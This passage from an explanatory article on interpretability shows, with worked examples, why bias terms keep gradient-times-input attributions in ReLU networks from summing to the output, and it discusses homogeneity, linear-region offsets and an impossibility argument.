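# Bias terms in ReLU networks and why gradient-times-input attributions do not add up to the output

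## What gradient times input measures and what adding up means

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into output numbers, such as a score for each object the image might show. Feature attribution gives each input, such as a pixel, word or table column, a score for its contribution to one of those outputs. Gradient times input is one of the simplest attribution methods. It multiplies each input value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that input. A single backward pass through the network is enough to compute the scores for all the inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a variant in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to trace the computations behind a language model's answers, multiplying the activation of each internal neuron by a modified gradient.

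For most networks, the scores do not add up to the output. Each neuron adds a constant, called a bias, that does not depend on the input, and the gradient with respect to the input does not include added constants. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the biases account for the entire gap between the sum of the scores and the output.

### Neurons, gates and logits

A neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and then adds its bias b:

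z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay the same for every input. A ReLU neuron passes z through the ReLU activation function, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's gate at a given input is 1 (on) if z is positive and 0 (off) if not. The bias shifts the point at which the gate changes. With one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10, the neuron stays off until the input passes 10.

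Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole stack as

f(x) = Wᵐ φ(Wᵐ⁻¹ φ(… φ(W¹x + b¹) …) + bᵐ⁻¹) + bᵐ

where W¹ holds the weights of the first layer, b¹ its biases, and so on up to layer m, and φ is the activation function. The last layer has no activation function. Convolutional layers, which many image models use, fit the same formula, since they too compute weighted sums.

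A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 2)
f = 2h₁ + h₂ + 3

The network's biases are −1, −2 and 3. At the input (1, 2), the first neuron computes 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, so its gate is 1. The second neuron computes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so its gate is 0 and it outputs 0. The network's output is 2·4 + 0 + 3 = 11.

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. The neuron's value is the class's logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Most attribution work explains the logit and leaves softmax out. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who searched for the image that best represents a class, pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a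 class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

Scale is also a problem, which *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ is 0.5 when both inputs are zero, so the inputs can raise it by at most 0.5. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets credit for the full 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although x₁ has not changed. When the output is the plain sum x₁ + x₂, x₁ gets 100 in both cases. From here on, f stands for a single logit, or for any other single output before a function like the sigmoid is applied.

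### The gradient as a list of sensitivities

The gradient of f at an input x is a list with one number per feature. Each number, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output with respect to that feature when the other features are held fixed. If ∂f/∂x₁ is 5, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.05.

The slope of a ReLU equals its gate, which is 1 where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off. Each path from a feature to the output therefore contributes the product of its weights if every neuron along it is on, and zero otherwise. The sensitivity to the feature is the sum of these contributions. In the small network at (1, 2), only h₁ is on, so the sensitivity to x₁ is 1·2 = 2 and the sensitivity to x₂ is 2·2 = 4. The biases affect the sensitivity only by helping to decide which neurons are on, because the slope of a constant is zero.

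Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to make a picture called a saliency map. They began with a linear class score, w·I + b for an image I, where large weights mark the pixels that matter. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The map shows the largest absolute gradient among the colour channels at each pixel. Both the linear score and the approximation include a constant b, which is not used in the map.

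### Linear models and their intercept

A linear model computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each product wᵢxᵢ is the contribution of input i, and the products add up to f(x) − b, the prediction without the bias. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect these products when debugging linear models.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a financial example to show why the products differ from the weights. A model predicts capital after ten years from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The weights give the return on each additional dollar, so the next dollar should go to x₂, which returns 10 against 1.05 for x₁. But if the investor has 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂, the products are 105,000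 and 10,000, so x₁ contributes most of the final 115,000 dollars.

Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes how the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and global if it describes how much of the output the feature supplies. These terms can be confusing because many surveys call any explanation of a single prediction "local", which covers both kinds. According to Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, the two kinds almost always identify different features as important in practical deep networks.

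If the investment model also includes a guaranteed payment of 5,000 dollars, the prediction becomes 120,000 dollars, but the products still sum to 115,000. The difference is the intercept, which is the same for every investor, so we can state it once and ignore it when comparing them.

Other methods leave the intercept aside as well. Occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records the drop in output, gives

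(w·x + b) − (w·x − wᵢxᵢ + b) = wᵢxᵢ

and b cancels. Ancona and colleagues proved that all the methods they compared coincide on linear models, and later work generalized the point. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that three common requirements (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) force any attribution method to give exactly these products on a linear model. The same agreement appears in explanations by concepts instead of raw features, where *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves it for outputs that are linear in the concepts apart from a constant.

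How a linear model's output splits between the products and the intercept depends on where the zero of each feature lies. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 255 and f = 0.1x + 2. At x = 200, the product is 20 and the intercept is 2. Image pipelines commonly subtract an average brightness, say 100, from every pixel before the model receives it. To make the same predictions from the shifted brightness z = x − 100, the model must become 0.1z + 12. The same pixel now has a product of 10 and an intercept of 12, although the prediction is still 22. The product measures the pixel's effect relative to zero, which may represent a black pixel or an average one.

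### Gradient times input

Gradient times input carries the products of the linear model over to networks. The score of feature i is

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

with the gradient taking the place of the weights. The score keeps its sign, so a feature can count against the output as well as for it.

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the method in May 2016 to sharpen saliency maps. They wrote that multiplying the gradient by the input "substantially" improved the maps, and their evidence was a side-by-side figure of example images from an image classifier. The paper was about another method, DeepLIFT, and used gradient times input mainly as a baseline. On a network that detects two short patterns in DNA sequences, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns and gradient times input missed one. Ancona and colleagues later pointed out that multiplying by an image may make a map look sharp simply because the image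 is sharp.

The 2016 paper also gave the method a meaning beyond its looks. Near x, a first-order (straight-line) approximation predicts the output at the zero input as f(0) ≈ f(x) − x·∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient. Rearranging,

x·∇f(x) ≈ f(x) − f(0)

so the scores together estimate how much output would disappear if the whole input went to zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, because the slope is the same all the way down. In a network the slope at x may not hold for the rest of the journey, since gates flip along the way. Gradient times input thus takes the sensitivity at one point and uses it to answer a question about supply.

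### Two meanings of adding up

Completeness is the property that attribution scores sum to the quantity they explain. It comes in two forms, and Wang and colleagues list both under the one name. With a₁ to aₙ as the scores, they are

a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x)

a₁ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the lower equation, x′ is a baseline, a reference input against which the method measures the change in output. It could be a black image or the average of the training data. Other names for the property include summation-to-delta, efficiency and conservation.

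The two forms agree when the output at the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to look for a baseline where it is close to zero, because the scores then divide up the output itself and one can ignore the baseline. If the output at the baseline is not zero, it remains as a constant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include this constant in their general additive model, which is a sum of feature scores plus a separate term, f(x′), that belongs to no feature.

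People want completeness because it gives the scores the same units as the output. If the logit is 8 and a pixel region scores 3, the region accounts for 3 of the 8, and the other features must account for the rest. Without completeness, a score of 3 is only larger than a score of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues see completeness as a check that the attributions account for the whole output. They think it is most desirable when someone uses the output's numeric value, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums, and less important when a system only picks the top label. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) compares it to cost sharing, in which the participants' shares must add up to the bill.

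Completeness is a weak guarantee, since even a rule that gives the entire output to the top-left pixel satisfies it. Wang and colleagues note that one equation cannot determine many unknown scores, and that axioms of this kind may not be enough for a useful explanation. The scores can also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this for f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The scores are ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0), and 0 and 1 from (1, 0). Both pairs sum to 1, the change in output.

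In work on language models, "complete" also has a meaning unrelated to attributions adding up. Researchers call a circuit, a small set of neurons responsible for a behaviour, complete if disabling it removes the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use the word in both senses within a few pages.

### Why the leftover is harder to ignore in a network

In a linear model, gradient times input satisfies the baseline form of completeness with a baseline of zero. The output at zero is b, and the products sum to f(x) − b. It fails the form without a baseline by the same b every time. The small network from above fails both:

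| Input | Gates of h₁, h₂ | Output | Scores of x₁, x₂ | Sum of scores | Output minus output at (0, 0) | Output minus sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 11 | 2, 8 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1, 1 | 12 | 10, 3 | 13 | 9 | −1 |

The last column shows the part of the output that the scores leave out. It is 3, 1 and −1 for the three inputs, although the network's three biases are the same each time. No single constant added to the sums would therefore make them equal the output for all three inputs.

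The same thing happens inside a single neuron. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a ReLU that has a bias of −10. When the input is just below 10, the neuron is off, and the input and the bias both score zero. When the input is 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input gives the input a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10, so the input's score jumps by about 10 while the output barely changes.

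Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that leaving out the bias seems harmless in a linear model but not in a network, where every neuron has its own bias and no single constant can stand in for them all. The offset, the part of the output that gradient times input leaves out, is constant only within a linear region, a set of inputs that share the same gates. Some recent work therefore reports the offset next to the scores for each input. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) lists gradient times input for every class and adds a column for the biases, so that each row sums to the output up to rounding error.

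## The offset in each linear region

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum, bias included, multiplied by its gate. Once we know all the gates at an input x, we can replace every ReLU in the network with a multiplication by 1 or 0. Only weighted sums and added constants remain, and these combine into a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

f(x) = w_x · x + b_x

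The weights w_x are the gradient at x, and the constant b_x is the offset. Both have the subscript x because they depend on the gates, which depend on the input. The gates do not change inside a linear region, so every input there has the same w_x and b_x.

### A network with four regions

The network below has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)
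f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

With g₁ and g₂ as the gates of the two neurons, the output is

f = 2g₁(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − g₂(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5

and collecting the terms gives

f = (2g₁ − g₂)x₁ + (2g₁ + g₂)x₂ + (0.5 − 2g₁ − g₂)

The last bracket is the offset. At the input (2, 1), both weighted sums equal 2, so both gates are 1 and the network computes x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5. Gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 3, which sum to 5, but the output is 2.5 because of the offset of −2.5. This offset differs from each individual bias because it combines all three. The bias of h₁ contributes 2·(−1) = −2, the bias of h₂ contributes (−1)·1 = −1, and the output's own bias adds 0.5.

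Two gates allow four combinations, and each of them occurs somewhere in the plane. The table has one input from each region.

| Input | Gates of h₁, h₂ | Gradient | Scores of x₁, x₂ | Sum of scores | Offset | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 1 | (1, 3) | 2, 3 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 2) | 1, 0 | (2, 2) | 1, 4 | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0, 1 | (−1, 1) | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
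| (−1, 0.5) | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores sum to 5 at both (2, 1) and (0.5, 2), but the outputs differ by 1, a difference that the scores alone don't show.

At (−1, 0.5) both neurons are off. The gradient is zero, so both inputs score zero and the whole output of 0.5 is offset. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss a similar case with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0. This score correctly reflects that a small change to x does not change the output, but it is an odd account of where the output came from, because the output at x = 0 is 0.

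The offset falls from 0.5 at (−1, 0.5) to −2.5 at (2, 1) because two ReLUs that are inactive at the first input are active at the second, so their biases now contribute to the offset. The offset is therefore independent of the input only within a single linear region.

One forward pass at an input x gives f(x), and one backward pass gives the gradient w_x, so the offset at x is f(x) − w_x · x.

Trained networks can have so many regions that almost every input has its own offset. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) counts the regions that contain at least one training example. A network with four layers of 40 ReLU neurons, trained on a curve with a single input, had 64 such regions for 1,600 training points. A network of the same size, trained on credit data with 35 features, had 7,423 regions for roughly 7,900 training examples. Sudjianto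 and colleagues regard regions with a single example as a sign of overfitting and merge them into larger neighbours. These networks are small, but the counts show that a single "typical" offset might tell us little about a particular prediction.

### The offset layer by layer

In a deeper network it is convenient to collect the gates of a whole layer into a matrix. The gate matrix Dˡ has the gates of layer l on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a list of activations by Dˡ keeps the entries whose gate is 1 and sets the others to zero. With the weights and biases numbered by layer as before, a network with two layers of ReLU neurons becomes

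h¹ = D¹(W¹x + b¹)
h² = D²(W²h¹ + b²)
f = W³h² + b³

Putting h¹ into the equation for h², and the result into the equation for f, gives

f = W³D²W²D¹W¹x + W³D²W²D¹b¹ + W³D²b² + b³

The matrix product in front of x is the gradient w_x. The other three terms do not contain x, and their sum is the offset. With m layers the same substitution gives

b_x = bᵐ + WᵐDᵐ⁻¹bᵐ⁻¹ + WᵐDᵐ⁻¹Wᵐ⁻¹Dᵐ⁻²bᵐ⁻² + … + WᵐDᵐ⁻¹⋯W²D¹b¹

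The offset has one term per layer. Each bias passes through its own neuron's gate and then through all the weights and gates above it.

Several groups have published this derivation for different purposes. Heinecke and Hwang (2019), in *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks*, wanted an exact list of the affine functions in a network for signal processing. Sudjianto and colleagues state it as a theorem and apply it to credit-risk models. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, start with a network without biases, where gradient-times-input scores sum exactly to the output, and then add the sum over layers that comes from the biases. They also cover convolutional layers, where the gates multiply the layer's output entry by entry. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the result to graph networks, which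 work on data such as molecules or social networks.

The formula can be read as a sum over paths, like a feature's sensitivity. A bias enters the network at its own neuron, so its paths run from that neuron to the output. Its contribution is its value times the sum of the weight products along those paths, counting only paths on which every neuron is on. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to give each bias a share of the offset.

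If all paths from a neuron to the output run through closed gates, the neuron's bias has no effect on the offset. To see this, we can put one more neuron on top of the example network:

k = ReLU(f − 3)
y = k + 1

At (0.5, 2), f is 3.5, so k is on and y is 1.5. The scores are still 1 and 4, and the offset is −1.5 − 3 + 1 = −3.5. At (2, 1), f is 2.5, so k is off and y is 1. The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both on, but because k is off, their biases do not affect the output, and neither does the 0.5 in f or the −3 in k. The offset is 1, the only bias added after k.

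A neuron that is off blocks only the paths that run through it. In a layer with several neurons, biases from earlier layers can still reach the output through the neurons that are on. If a whole layer is off, nothing from earlier layers gets through, and the output is constant throughout the region. Sudjianto and colleagues give an example with two neurons in the first layer and four in the second, where each second-layer neuron has a bias of −0.3. Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second layer receives only its own biases. Because these are negative, the second layer is off too, and the output is just the bias of the output neuron.

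Closed gates also make "linear region" ambiguous. In the extended network, k can be off with any of the four combinations of gates for h₁ and h₂. These count as four regions if regions are defined by gates, but the network computes the same function, y = 1, on all of them. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares six definitions of a region, some based on gates and others on the affine function. The choice of definition affects the number of regions but not the offset at a given input.

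One can also stop the substitution at a hidden layer and score its activations instead of the inputs. The leftover then contains only the contributions of the biases above that layer. In the example network at (2, 1), h₁ and h₂ are both 2, and their gradients are 2 and −1. Their scores of 4 and −2 sum to 2, which is the output minus its bias of 0.5. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) gives such an exact decomposition for every layer of a network. In its example, the image classifier VGG-16 gives a picture of a gazelle a score of 23.7 for the class "gazelle". Adding the scores of the activations at layer 6 to the contributions of the biases in layers 7 to 16 recovers the 23.7.

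### What happens at a boundary

Suppose a neuron has weights w, bias b and an outgoing weight v to the output. While it is off, it contributes nothing. While it is on, it contributes

v(w · x + b) = v w · x + v b

so when the neuron turns on, the gradient jumps by v·w and the offset jumps by v·b. The neuron turns on where its weighted sum crosses zero, and there w · x + b = 0. The sum of the scores therefore jumps by v w · x = −v b, which exactly cancels the jump in the offset. The output does not jump, but the attribution does.

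The same holds for neurons in later layers of a deep network. Within a region, each neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the input. For these neurons, w and b are the weights and constant of that function, and v is the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation.

In the example network, h₁ turns on when x₁ + x₂ passes 1. Its outgoing weight is 2, so the gradient jumps by (2, 2) and the offset by −2. The inputs (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5) lie on either side of the boundary, and the output is −0.49 at both:

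| Input | Scores of x₁, x₂ | Sum of scores | Offset | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.5) | −0.49, 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.5 | −0.49 |
| (0.51, 0.5) | 0.51, 1.5 | 2.01 | −2.5 | −0.49 |

The score of x₁ changes sign at the boundary, so x₁ appears to count against the output on one side and in favour of it on the other.

The simplest case is the neuron ReLU(x − 10) from the DeepLIFT paper, where v = 1, w = 1 and b = −10. DeepLIFT avoids the jump in gradient-times-input at x = 10 by measuring changes from a baseline. With a baseline of 0, the output at x = 10.01 has risen by 0.01, so DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01 and the bias a score of 0. In effect, it replaces the slope at the input, which is 1, with the average slope between the baseline and the input, which is about 0.001. This average rises with x, reaching 0.5 at x = 20, although the function's slope is 1 everywhere above 10.

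Whether the jump is a fault is debatable. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed to the DeepLIFT example and found it unintuitive that tiny changes in the input can cause large changes in an explanation, but granted that this may be unavoidable for a method whose explanation depends only on the region. In defence of the gradient, the slope of ReLU(x − 10) does change from 0 to 1 at x = 10. Multiplying by x turns that change of 1 in the slope into a change of 10 in the score.

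Shrikumar and colleagues describe these jumps as "discontinuities caused by bias terms". This is right for a neuron with one input, because without a bias the neuron would turn on at x = 0, where the score is zero. With several inputs, individual scores can jump even without a bias. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) turns on when x₁ exceeds x₂. Near (5, 5), the scores then jump from 0 and 0 to about 5 and −5, while their sum stays close to 0. Removing the biases therefore makes the sum of the scores continuous, but not necessarily the individual scores.

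At a point exactly on a boundary, the attribution depends on whether a convention counts the neuron as on or off. Heinecke and Hwang set the gate to 0 when the weighted sum is exactly zero, and say the choice is irrelevant because the affine functions on the two sides agree there. Sudjianto and colleagues count such a neuron as on. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example network, the first convention gives scores of −0.5 and 0.5 with an offset of −0.5, and the second gives 0.5 and 1.5 with an offset of −2.5. Both add up to the output, −0.5, but the attributions differ. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) treats a boundary point as compatible with more than one pattern of gates. Inputs rarely lie exactly on a boundary, but many lie close to one.

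### Cones and polyhedra

The shape of the regions also depends on the biases. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by c. The signs of the sums stay the same, so the gates do too, and the layer's outputs are also multiplied by c. The same happens in every later layer. A region that contains an input therefore contains the whole ray from the origin through that input. Regions of this shape are called cones, and Heinecke and Hwang prove that the regions of a bias-free ReLU network are always convex cones.

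Without its biases, the example network would have boundaries along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, which cross at the origin and cut the plane into four wedges. The biases shift these lines to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1, which cross at (0, 1). Scaling an input can now change its gates. At (0, 0.5), h₁ is off and h₂ is on, but scaling this input by 4 gives (0, 2), where h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

With biases, the regions are polyhedra, flat-sided shapes that may be closed or extend to infinity. If we add a third neuron, ReLU(x₂), to the example network, its boundary is the line x₂ = 0, and the three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without biases, there would be no triangle because all three lines would pass through the origin. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, proves that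 biases let a region of a single ReLU layer have several corners anywhere in space, instead of one corner at the origin.

Neurons in higher layers subdivide the regions formed by the layers below. The network of Sudjianto and colleagues has two neurons in its first layer and four in its second. The first layer has no biases and divides the plane into four quadrants that meet at the origin. The second layer, whose biases are −0.3, divides these quadrants into 11, 5, 5 and 1 regions, 22 in all. The quadrant where both first-layer neurons are off stays whole because the second layer receives the same input everywhere in it.

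A region with biases is a slice through a cone in a space with one more dimension. Each bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In the larger space that includes this input, the network has no biases, so its regions are cones, and setting the extra input to 1 gives the original regions. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) describe this construction for a single layer in *Bias Also Matters*, and they also find that trained image classifiers lose accuracy without their offsets.

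The extra input also shows that multiplying x by 100 has the same effect on the gates as dividing every bias by 100. Far from the origin, therefore, the gates are mostly the same as in the network without biases. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) describes the same pattern for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums. When the biases are small, most regions are cones, and the others are small and lie close to the origin. For ReLU networks with random weights, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that at sufficiently large inputs the gradient is, with high probability, very similar to the gradient of the same network with its biases set to zero.

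The offset remains far from the origin, but it can be small relative to the output. At (200, 100), the example network has the same gates as at (2, 1), so the offset is still −2.5. The scores are 200 and 300, and their sum of 500 is close to the output of 497.5, whereas at (2, 1) the sum was twice the output.

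## When gradient times input adds up, and why no input map always can

Every term of the offset contains a bias, so a ReLU network without biases has an offset of zero in every region, and its gradient-times-input scores sum exactly to the output. We can also derive this result from how the output changes when we scale the input, which avoids writing out the layers and shows which other kinds of network have the property.

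### Scaling the input

A function f is homogeneous of degree 1 if multiplying its input by any positive number k multiplies its output by k:

f(kx) = k·f(x)

Bias-free ReLU networks have this property because scaling the input scales every weighted sum in every layer and leaves the gates alone. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions then gives

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

which is completeness for gradient times input. To prove it, hold x fixed and differentiate both sides of f(kx) = k·f(x) with respect to k. By the chain rule the left side gives ∇f(kx)·x, and the right side gives f(x). Setting k = 1 finishes the proof.

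The proof uses the gradient at x, which may not exist at a boundary point. The attributions still sum to the output there, whether the gate is set to 0 or 1.

Without its biases, the four-region example network becomes f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (2, 1) the output is 2·3 − 1 = 5, the gradient is (1, 3), and the scores are 2 and 3. At (4, 2) the output is 10 and the scores are 4 and 6. Two networks can have the same scores at an input but different outputs, since the network with biases has the same gradient at (2, 1), and therefore the same scores, but its output there is 2.5.

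Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Jacobian Representation of Neural Networks*, an early version of their full-gradient paper, derive the result from a first-order approximation. For a tiny ε, homogeneity gives f((1 + ε)x) = f(x) + ε·f(x), while the first-order approximation gives f(x) + ε·∇f(x)·x. Equating the two gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. They stress that this relation is exact even though the proof uses an approximation. The function is a straight line inside a linear region, so a small enough step introduces no error.

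*Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) uses Euler's theorem to split the output of a bias-free network between two groups of inputs. It states the theorem for continuously differentiable functions and for all real k. ReLU networks meet neither condition. They have kinks, and negative k fails because ReLU(−1) is 0 while −ReLU(1) is −1. The result still holds because the proof uses only values of k close to 1.

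The theorem also holds in the other direction, so if the scores sum to the output everywhere, the function is homogeneous. The network may still have biases, because biases can cancel. For example,

f = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1

equals x for every x. It has three biases and two regions, and the offset is zero in both.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the standard example of scaling the weights rather than the input: multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network with m layers by k multiplies the output by kᵐ. If we score each weight by its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, the scores sum to m times the output. The bias-free network above has two layers and outputs 5 at (2, 1), so its scores there sum to 10.

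### Which layers keep the property

If every layer of a network is homogeneous of degree 1, so is the whole network, because each layer passes the factor k to the next. So it is enough to check each layer separately.

| Operation | Result when its input is multiplied by k > 0 | Degree 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, convolution, average pooling | k times the old result | Yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | k times the old result | Yes |
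| Max pooling, min pooling | k times the old result, since the order of the values does not change | Yes |
| Skip connection (adding an earlier activation to a later one) | k times the old result, if both parts scale | Yes |
| Adding a bias b | kz + b, where scaling would require kz + kb | No |
| Batch normalization with a stored mean μ and spread σ | (kz − μ)/σ, where scaling would require k(z − μ)/σ | No |
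| Sigmoid, softmax | Stays between 0 and 1 | No |
| Multiplying two activations | k² times the old result | No, degree 2 |

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove the property for activation functions made of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The bend has to be at zero. A ReLU capped at 6 breaks homogeneity, because scaling can push a neuron past 6. Skip connections don't break homogeneity by themselves, so homogeneous networks can have fairly complex architectures.

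*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) includes batch normalization in the class of networks it studies. This is consistent with the table because the paper's decomposition counts the stored means among the biases. A network with batch normalization but no bias parameters can therefore still have an offset.

If an image classifier is homogeneous, lowering an image's contrast by multiplying the normalized pixel values by a number between 0 and 1 shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so the top class stays the same. Hesse and colleagues tested this on the image classifier AlexNet and on a version trained without biases. As they reduced the contrast, AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free version's accuracy did not change.

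The property also forces the output to be zero at the zero input. Both forms of completeness therefore hold with zero as the baseline, but the network cannot prefer one class over another when every input is zero. Hesse and colleagues warn that this can be a problem in some applications. They add that scores measured from zero tend to be small for features whose values are near zero, which can be misleading.

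### Higher degrees and integrated gradients

A function is homogeneous of degree k if f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x) for every positive α. Differentiating this with respect to α as before gives

∇f(x)·x = k·f(x)

so gradient times input overshoots by a factor of k. Hesse and colleagues show that integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, correct the overshoot exactly. With a baseline of zero and a degree of at least 1, the integrated-gradients score of feature i is

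(1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the proof, differentiating f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x) with respect to feature i shows that the gradient at αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. Integrated gradients average the gradient at αx over all α from 0 to 1, and the average of αᵏ⁻¹ is 1/k.

The product x₁x₂ has degree 2. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2, but the output is 1. Halving the scores gives ½ for each feature, which matches integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0).

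For a bias-free ReLU network k is 1, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same scores, and one backward pass is enough instead of the 20 to 300 gradient computations that integrated gradients usually need. Hesse and colleagues measured the average relative difference between the two methods' scores on three image classifiers. With biases, the difference was 79.0% for AlexNet, 97.8% for VGG-16 and 93.8% for ResNet-50. In the versions trained without biases, it was 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, and they attributed the remaining difference to the numerical approximation of the integral.

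### The impossibility claim

Most networks have biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret argue that there is a limit to what even a better set of input scores can do for them. For piecewise-linear functions, they argue, no attribution that gives one number to each input can have two desirable properties at once, region constancy and completeness.

Let D be the number of input features, and let S be the attribution, a list of D numbers. The definitions are as follows:

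- S is region-constant if it is the same for every input in a linear region and depends only on that region's weights w and offset b. (Srinivas and Fleuret call this "weak dependence".)
- S is complete if there is a function φ that recovers the output from the attribution and the input, φ(S, x) = f(x).
- S is complete with a baseline x′ if a function of S, x, the baseline and the baseline's attribution recovers f(x) − f(x′).

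This definition of completeness is looser than the usual one because the scores need not sum to any particular value. It only requires a function φ that recovers the output from the scores and the input. The gradient is region-constant, and in a bias-free ReLU network it is also complete, with φ(S, x) = S·x. Gradient times input combines the gradient with x, so it changes within a region and is not region-constant.

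The proof supposes that S has both properties and looks at a single region.

1. The function on the region has D + 1 parameters, the D weights in w and the offset b.
2. By region constancy, S depends on nothing else, so it is a map from D + 1 numbers to D numbers.
3. Such a map must send two different sets of parameters, (w, b) and (w′, b′), to the same S.
4. By completeness, φ(S, x) equals both w·x + b and w′·x + b′ at every x in the region.
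5. Two affine functions that agree throughout an open region have the same parameters, which contradicts step 3.

If the attribution S is the gradient, the functions x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 both have S = (1, 3). At the input (2, 1) their outputs are 5 and 2.5, so no function φ of the attribution and the input can give the correct output for both.

### Does the proof work?

Step 4 requires completeness to mean that a single φ works for all f, because it applies the same φ to two different functions. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that any attribution is complete if we choose φ(S, x) = f(x). That is true if φ can differ between networks, but a single φ receives only S and x, so it cannot be defined this way for all f. Requiring φ to use S would not have ruled out such choices, because one could still add a term to f(x) that involves S and equals zero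 for the network in question.

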